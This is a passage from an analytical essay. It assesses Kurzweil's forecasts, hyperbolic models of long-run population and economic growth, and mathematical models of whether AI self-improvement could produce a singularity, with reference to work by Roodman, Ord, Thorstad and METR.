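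Scores also depend on how a judge divides a forecast into claims. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed forecast got half credit. Luu's method has the opposite bias. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked the whole prediction false because genetic algorithms were not.

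### Which fields went well

Forecasts about raw computing power did best. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu accepted this as technically true but did not count it, because "calculation" has no fixed meaning. Leaving it out lowers Kurzweil's score in the area where he had a century of data.

Forecasts about software did fairly well, but often came true late. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech transcription and usable translation had arrived only in the few years before 2020, and that the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Forecasts about virtual reality did worst. The judges of the forecasts for 2019 were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false and all of which concerned lifelike virtual presence or touch.

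In medicine, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was actually rising at the time by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. In nanotechnology, Kurzweil expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of computer circuit by 2019, but the industry still used silicon. These failures are stronger evidence against extending his law beyond computing than against the law as applied to computing itself.

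The two statements for 2019 that the judges rated most accurate were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue. Neither depends on accelerating technology, so a high score made up of such statements would be weak evidence for Kurzweil's theory. Luu's comparison with other forecasters has the same problem, because the scores depend partly on what kind of forecasts each person makes. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against other people's wild claims. The physicist Michio Kaku, who makes bold forecasts like Kurzweil's, scored 3 percent. Armstrong suspects that most people would have done worse than Kurzweil if they had tried to predict 2019 in 1999. This is plausible, but nobody collected such predictions for comparison.

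### The forecast for 2029

These averages are a poor guide to 2029 because they mix hundreds of claims on subjects from roads to medicine. Kurzweil made his forecast for 2029 in 1999 and has kept the date. It is a single claim about AI, the field that has advanced fastest since then, and it may turn out to be too late, although most of his failed predictions were too early.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes Ray Kurzweil as writing that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, the first wager on the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets site. The bet's terms are stricter than the usual description of the test. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least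 as human as most of the people.

The date looks more realistic now than it did in 2010, when Rennie reported that many neuroscientists and AI researchers considered it highly unrealistic. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the person. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, they picked it 73 percent of the time. A two-hour test with skilled interviewers would be harder to pass.

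AI has also advanced quickly at work that people find difficult. Clark lists passing the bar exam in March 2023, a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and a gold-medal score a year later. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

AI is further behind on everyday professional work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large gain in thirteen months, but the model still fell short on most projects.

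Kurzweil's forecast therefore looks likely to come true for conversation, perhaps early. It is less certain that AI will match people at everything, because it has reached human level in some abilities but not others. A system can help to prove a famous theorem and still deliver a freelance project that the client would reject. Such a system would also have to hide some of its strengths to pass the Turing test, because answering a hard mathematics question in seconds would reveal that it isn't human.

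His 1999 prediction that life expectancy would reach 120 by 2029 is far off, as the American figure is about 79.

### When a correct date supports the theory

If a machine wins Kurzweil's bet for him in 2028, that alone will be weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because many people have predicted dates. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, often fifty years apart, and with such a spread at least one is bound to be nearly right.

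A prediction can also come true for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. They were not, but the COVID-19 pandemic made both predictions true for a while in many countries in 2020.

The intermediate steps would provide better evidence than one correct date, which is much easier to get right by luck. Kurzweil's expectation that brain models would supply the software has already failed, but his reasoning about hardware could still prove right. If cheap computing sets the pace, abilities should tend to appear when the computing they need becomes affordable. Forecasters who rely on hardware trends should also predict the arrival of many separate abilities better than forecasters who ignore those trends.

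Armstrong and Sotala also propose checking a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still hold. They argue that Moore's law passes fairly well because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. They distinguish "grind", steady work that people can schedule, from "insight", which cannot be scheduled. A forecast of AI from hardware trends is sound only if grind is enough to produce AI.

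Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI's part in the eventual proof suggests that enough computing can sometimes produce insight too. That supports Kurzweil's general view that computing drives discovery, but not his estimate of when a machine would match a brain.

Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he said that a flattening of hardware progress in the early 2000s would be a sign that the forecast was failing. Hardware progress did not flatten, and superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005. At the end of 2026, AI surpasses almost everyone at some intellectual tasks but not all, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

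Vinge made a stronger claim than Kurzweil for about the same date. He expected greater-than-human intelligence, with the singularity soon after, whereas Kurzweil expects human-level AI and puts the singularity sixteen years later. If broadly superhuman AI appears by 2030, Vinge's forecast will have been more accurate, and Kurzweil's long interval will need a new justification.

### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

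Sceptics suspect that people predict the singularity will come just early enough to save them from death. The suspicion goes back to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, who in 1993 compared the dates by which her colleagues expected people to upload their minds into computers with the dates on which those colleagues would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the dates reportedly matched for every colleague, but nobody kept the data. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later made the observation a "law" and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

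The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions of human-level AI whose forecasters' lifespans they could estimate. Only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that death, about 17 percent would fall that close. Under the law, older forecasters should also predict a much shorter wait, but AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

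The result may not carry over to uploading or the singularity, which would offer a more direct escape from death than human-level AI. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his main dates do not fit Maes's pattern. His forecasts about ageing fit it better. In 2001 he expected that by about 2011 remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had postponed this by about 18 years, to 2029.

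Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the habit of predicting AI in 16 to 25 years, which 34 of the 95 predictions they examined did. A date in that range is close enough to be exciting but too distant for the forecast to be proved wrong soon. They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, but that finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert.

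In Armstrong's corrected count, 54 percent of forecasts by researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent of forecasts by other AI researchers. People may choose to work on human-level AI because they already expect it soon, so their optimism is not independent evidence that it is near.

### Where forecasts stand now

In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company to automate work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was about three decades away. The episode's description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives their dates as 2045 or later. The same month, other guests on his podcast presented a scenario in which AI begins improving itself explosively in 2027.

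Patel has since moved much closer to the early forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

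Erdil remains more cautious, but has also moved his dates earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel and Erdil forecast slightly different events, which may explain part of the ten years between their dates. AI could outdo every expert years before businesses have the robots, factories and permissions to automate all work. In 2010 Rennie could treat Kurzweil's date of 2029 as an outlier, but it is now close to Patel's date and well before Erdil's.

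## Whether long-run history points to a singularity

Other forecasters have predicted a break in this century without considering computers, by extrapolating from thousands of years of growth in the world's population and economy. The curves they fit are hyperbolic, so each reaches infinity at a specific date, which was 13 November 2026 in one forecast.

### People and ideas

The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The economist Michael Kremer turned this loop into a short model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

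Kremer assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Developing an invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level.

With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. Output per person, A·p^(α−1), stays at subsistence, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If 1 − α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to p, so the growth rate of population is too.

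The date of infinity follows from a few lines of calculus. Suppose that a quantity W grows at the rate g = s·W^B, where s and B are positive constants. In Kremer's model B is 1, and B = 0 would give ordinary exponential growth. Since dW/dt = s·W^(1+B), the quantity W^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. It reaches zero after W^(−B)/(sB) years, and at that moment W is infinite. Substituting g gives a simple rule:

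years left = 1/(B × g)

With B = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, infinity is 50 years away.

The model predicts that a larger population brings faster growth only for the whole world or for societies with no contact with each other, because ideas cross borders. Kremer pointed out that Belgium was rich because it could use technology from everywhere, despite having few inventors of its own. Among isolated societies, he found that those with larger initial populations had developed faster. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on the shape of a single curve, but there are only a handful of cases.

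### Doomsday

Three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had fitted a curve of this kind more than thirty years earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with animals such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose growth slows as they crowd one another. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three supposed that human population growth speeds up as numbers rise. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

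N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 percent. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to B = 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

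Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also ran their formula backwards, which gave a single human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The formula fitted two thousand years of data well, but it is clearly wrong for the distant past.

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer.

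| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 billion | over 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | over 8 billion |

For three decades, world population was ahead of the forecast. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the forecast date. It fell behind soon afterwards.

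The growth rate was already too low for the formula by 1980, though the forecast of total population did not visibly fail until the 1990s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required growth to keep rising, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 12.6 percent in 2019.

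### Why the trend broke

The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

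Kremer built a similar effect into the fuller version of his model. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise above subsistence. If richer people eventually have fewer children, population growth then slows, and the same loop that produced the acceleration can end it.

Von Foerster and colleagues had hoped for such a change. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too, but the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).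 Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the 1960 paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to happen. The 1960 paper's subtitle does make the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia.

The fall in births broke the link between higher output and more children, but ideas still raised output. Researchers who wanted to extend the trend therefore turned from population to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, a note by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long output took to double since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and finally 15, ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. Output also stopped accelerating, a little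 later than population.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, suggested that history contains a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In each jump, a faster-growing sector starts small inside the old economy and eventually dominates it. His preferred version, from a 2000 revision, has three such periods.

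| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If growth speeds up by a similar factor again, the economy will double every week or two. Hanson thought this might happen within a century. In one illustration, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

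The dates are the weakest part of his forecast. When he assumed that industry would multiply output about as much as farming or hunting had, the next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996, before he made the forecast. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Two past jumps are far too few to show how long a mode of growth lasts or how much faster the next one will be.

Hanson's curve fits the data much better than a simple hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent instead of 10 percent, although it also has more adjustable parameters. A variant with four modes, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. It also implies that growth is moving towards about 11 percent a year, but output took 19 years to double after 2000, a rate of less than 4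 percent a year.

A history of jumps can still end in a singularity. If each growth mode is a hundred times as fast as the one before and lasts for a similar number of doublings, each lasts a hundredth as long. Infinitely many modes would then fit into a finite time. Hanson did not extrapolate that far, and he expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next jump.

### Roodman's model

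David Roodman built his model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were real breaks from a steadily accelerating trend or large random fluctuations around it.

Roodman explains the feedback with the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much output to invest, so each input rises by four units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Every input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Without improvements in technology, growth would not accelerate in this way.

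Standard growth models avoid the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for such a model, used this assumption to explain the fairly steady growth of industrial countries. Roodman argues that the assumption is implausible over thousands of years, because richer societies can spend more on research.

For the statistical test, Roodman combined everything into one quantity, world output Y, which grows at the rate

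s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where δ is usually negative and represents decay, such as the loss of knowledge. The shocks matter because their effects accumulate. A plague that delays one invention also delays everything that people would have built on it.

Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people producing $400 each per year, and end in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. The fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the chance that it never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the model is correct, which Roodman does not believe.

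The model fits most of history well, but not the past two centuries. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low from 1990 onwards. The industrial revolution and the steady growth since therefore both look like real breaks.

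Accounting for the recent shortfall in growth moves the projected explosion from 2047 to about 2070. Under the rule above, an exponent of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047 imply growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.6 percent. Starting from that rate with the same exponent gives the later date. The model's date is earlier because it is based on the large size of the economy, which historically went with fast growth, and not on the slower growth of recent years.

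Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives only a limited flow of useful energy. He takes the result as a sign that the human system is unstable and may move far from its present path in either direction. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then collapsed to zero when the resources ran out. He chose the depletion rate himself and did not let people change their behaviour, so the simulation shows that a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

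### How good are the ancient numbers?

Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that premodern data cannot support such a precise story. Most of the early figures are educated guesses. Kremer and Roodman both used a population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later authors often copied earlier ones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500. The early output figures also depend on the population figures, because for many dates before 1500 Roodman estimated income by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series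 therefore shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed so many workers.

Roodman tested whether errors matter by raising the oldest figures to 2.7 times their original values and, separately, cutting them to about a third, with smaller changes for later dates. The median year of explosion moved only to 2043 and 2050. But each adjustment shifted all the early figures in the same direction, and errors in different directions could change the shape of the curve much more.

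Garfinkel's other objection was that a few separate jumps may explain the record as well as continuous acceleration does. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers produced growth in very different ways. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, for instance, while foragers had to carry what they owned. In one account of the industrial revolution, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines profitable, and cheap coal powered them. That explanation depends on local circumstances, not just on the size of the world's population.

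Average growth rates calculated from Kremer's population table show why this view is plausible.

| Period | Population, millions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 to 170 | 0.08% | 870 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% | 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 120 years |
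| 1900 to 1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% | 67 years |

Growth did not speed up between 4000 BC and 1500, even though the population rose about 60-fold. If the growth rate had been proportional to population, it would have averaged about eleven times as high after AD 1 as before. Even Roodman's exponent implies a rate more than three times as high.

Bad data could explain the discrepancy, but only if the error was very large. If the population in AD 1 was about 50 million instead of 170 million, growth would have roughly tripled, as Roodman's exponent requires. A figure of 50 million is near the edge of the 75 percent margin of error that Roodman cites for that date. Plagues and other bad luck might also have held growth down. Still, the figures as they stand fit a long plateau better than a smooth acceleration.

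Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong exponent. Garfinkel had mainly argued against B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to size, but any B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time, and a smaller B only delays it. Roodman accepted that the acceleration may have come in jumps, but pointed out that Hanson's jumps are also grounds for predicting another.

He is right about the mathematics, but the pre-industrial data do not clearly show that B is above zero. When Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. The strongest evidence that B is positive is therefore the change from farming to industry. If that change was a single unusual event, it is weak evidence of how growth responds to size at other times.

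### AI in place of people

AI could restore the link that broke in the 1960s. If machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, people can spend extra output on chips and electricity to run more of them. The additional machines would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. The number of workers would then depend on investment rather than on how many children people want.

The loop could also run faster with machines than it did with people, since a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that machines that can replace human labour might remove this limit.

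History gives some support to this argument. Growth has risen enormously at least once since people began to farm, so the steady rates of the past century need not continue. A forecaster in 1700 who ruled out faster growth because it had not happened recently would have been wrong. Roodman also notes that economists have no simple theory of why income per person in the leading economies has grown so steadily for two hundred years.

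But the historical record cannot show when the change will happen. Roodman's model has no variable for AI, and its 2047 date comes from treating the whole period since 10,000 BCE as a single process. If people stopped being part of the loop in the 1960s, that date applies only if something had already taken their place. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion, but his model does not show when AI will be able to do the work people did in the loop. Citing 2047 as evidence that such AI will exist by then would be circular.

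The record also does not show how strong the new loop would be. World population is about five times what it was in 1900, yet growth in output per person in the United States has stayed near its long-run average of 1.7 percent a year. One explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so it takes more and more researchers just to keep growth steady. For growth to accelerate, AI would have to overcome this and the delays in building factories and testing products.

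The number of years left depends heavily on B. Suppose that AI fully replaces people in the loop when the world economy is growing at 3 percent a year. If B is then 1, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years. With Roodman's 0.55 it takes 61 years, and with 0.1 it takes 333. Ancient population figures cannot show which value is right, because B would then depend on how much each additional AI system speeds up research and production.

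## Whether AI can make progress run away

Economists and AI researchers estimate how much AI would speed up its own development by using an equation that links research effort to technical progress and assuming that machines replace the human researchers.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, so dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is.

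The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless more researchers join.

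With a fixed number of researchers, technological growth keeps slowing. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to the rising population. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β.

AI changes the equation because better technology can then supply more researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. If AI can do research as well as people can, the research labour available is L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Ord sets out the result of this substitution:

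dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when the exponent of A is above 1, which happens only if λ is greater than β. This means the extra AI researchers that each improvement provides must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. The difference λ − β has the same role here as B had for world output.

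The table shows how much the results depend on β. In each case, λ is 0.8, computing power is fixed and the first doubling of AI efficiency takes one year.

| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 months | 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 12 years | 47 years |

In the first case, efficiency would become infinite about three months after the tenth doubling.

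In practice, AI companies also buy more chips. If computing power grows at a steady rate c and β is larger than λ, growth in efficiency settles at λc/(β − λ) instead of dying away. In the last row of the table, that is twice the growth rate of computing power. A loop that is too weak to run away could therefore still produce fast progress as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence, because A measures how many equally able researchers the same computers can run. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. But more labour would not solve every problem. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of system good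 at other tasks.

### The time each round takes

In the research equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, but AI development proceeds in rounds. A company has to design and train a system before it can use that system to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

He proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from those rounds add up to more than any limit. If every round takes at least, say, a week, growth stays finite however large the gains are, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

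A slight change in how fast the rounds shorten can decide whether there is a singularity. Suppose the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100.6 years. Even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A, the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time.

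The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over all the work of doubling it. Once they run on computers that are twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

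A minimum time per round removes the singularity. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value, with no minimum and with minimums of three months and one year.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | | 512 | 16 |
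| 10 years | | 537 million | 512 |

If each round takes at least three months, growth speeds up for less than four years and then becomes an ordinary exponential that multiplies speed by 16 every year. Raising the minimum to a year makes the result after ten years about a million times smaller.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Engineers may need decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, and companies need months to train a model with a better method. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but these changes affect only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, so the gains would probably run out soon.

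He therefore thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI takes over and shortens each round. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off near some limit. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of human-paced progress each year.

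It would be hard to tell from the data which path AI was on. A measure of ability whose growth rate rises by the same amount every month never becomes infinite, but many people would see a hyperbola if it grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how the loop will behave at levels of ability that nobody has reached.

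### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improvement can last long enough to matter. He disputes the strong claim that machines will come to exceed people in intelligence by roughly as much as people exceed mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an unusual forecast needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders offer very little.

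The philosopher David Chalmers argues that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing's modest advantage over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and he doubts that Turing's advantage as a designer was modest. Ord's mathematics supports the first objection, because evidence from a short stretch of the curve cannot establish how the whole curve behaves.

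Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He also cites the findings on Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept chips improving only by using far more labour and money. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject itself.

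The gain in chips over the same period was much larger than the eighteen-fold fall. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. For growth to stay steady in the research equation, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If an eighteen-fold increase in research was enough to offset a three-million-fold increase in A, then β is only about a fifth of λ. Chip research therefore easily meets the condition for hyperbolic growth, provided that AI researchers can do all of it and their number rises in step with the quality of chips.

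The economy as a whole gives the opposite result. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 1.7 percent a year, income rises by about a quarter in that time. If technology rises in line with income, β is about three times λ, and a loop that worked through ideas alone would slow down. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to determine whether AI progress can run away. That depends on how much improvement each unit of extra effort produces in the field concerned. Ord warns that the available measurements for AI are rough, and that near the borderline a small error in them reverses the forecast.

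Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks does not depend on these exponents. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the process becomes only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories, power stations and specialised equipment, and a delay in any of these can hold up the rest. This objection largely describes the same obstacle as Ord's minimum generation time, since the step that is hardest to speed up limits how short each round can be.

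Physical limits restrict how far the loop can go. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely creates too much heat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits rule out infinite growth, which few modellers believe in anyway, but they are little help in estimating how much improvement is possible before growth slows. Better software, for instance, can make AI systems more capable for some time after chips stop improving.

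Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers used exponentially more computing power and got roughly linear gains. He adds that the best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

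Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the programs' odds have improved exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and one candidate has since become the most widely quoted figure in AI forecasting.

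### What METR measured in 2026

The candidate is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

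The best AI systems had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Ord notes that the longest tasks in the test take people about that long.

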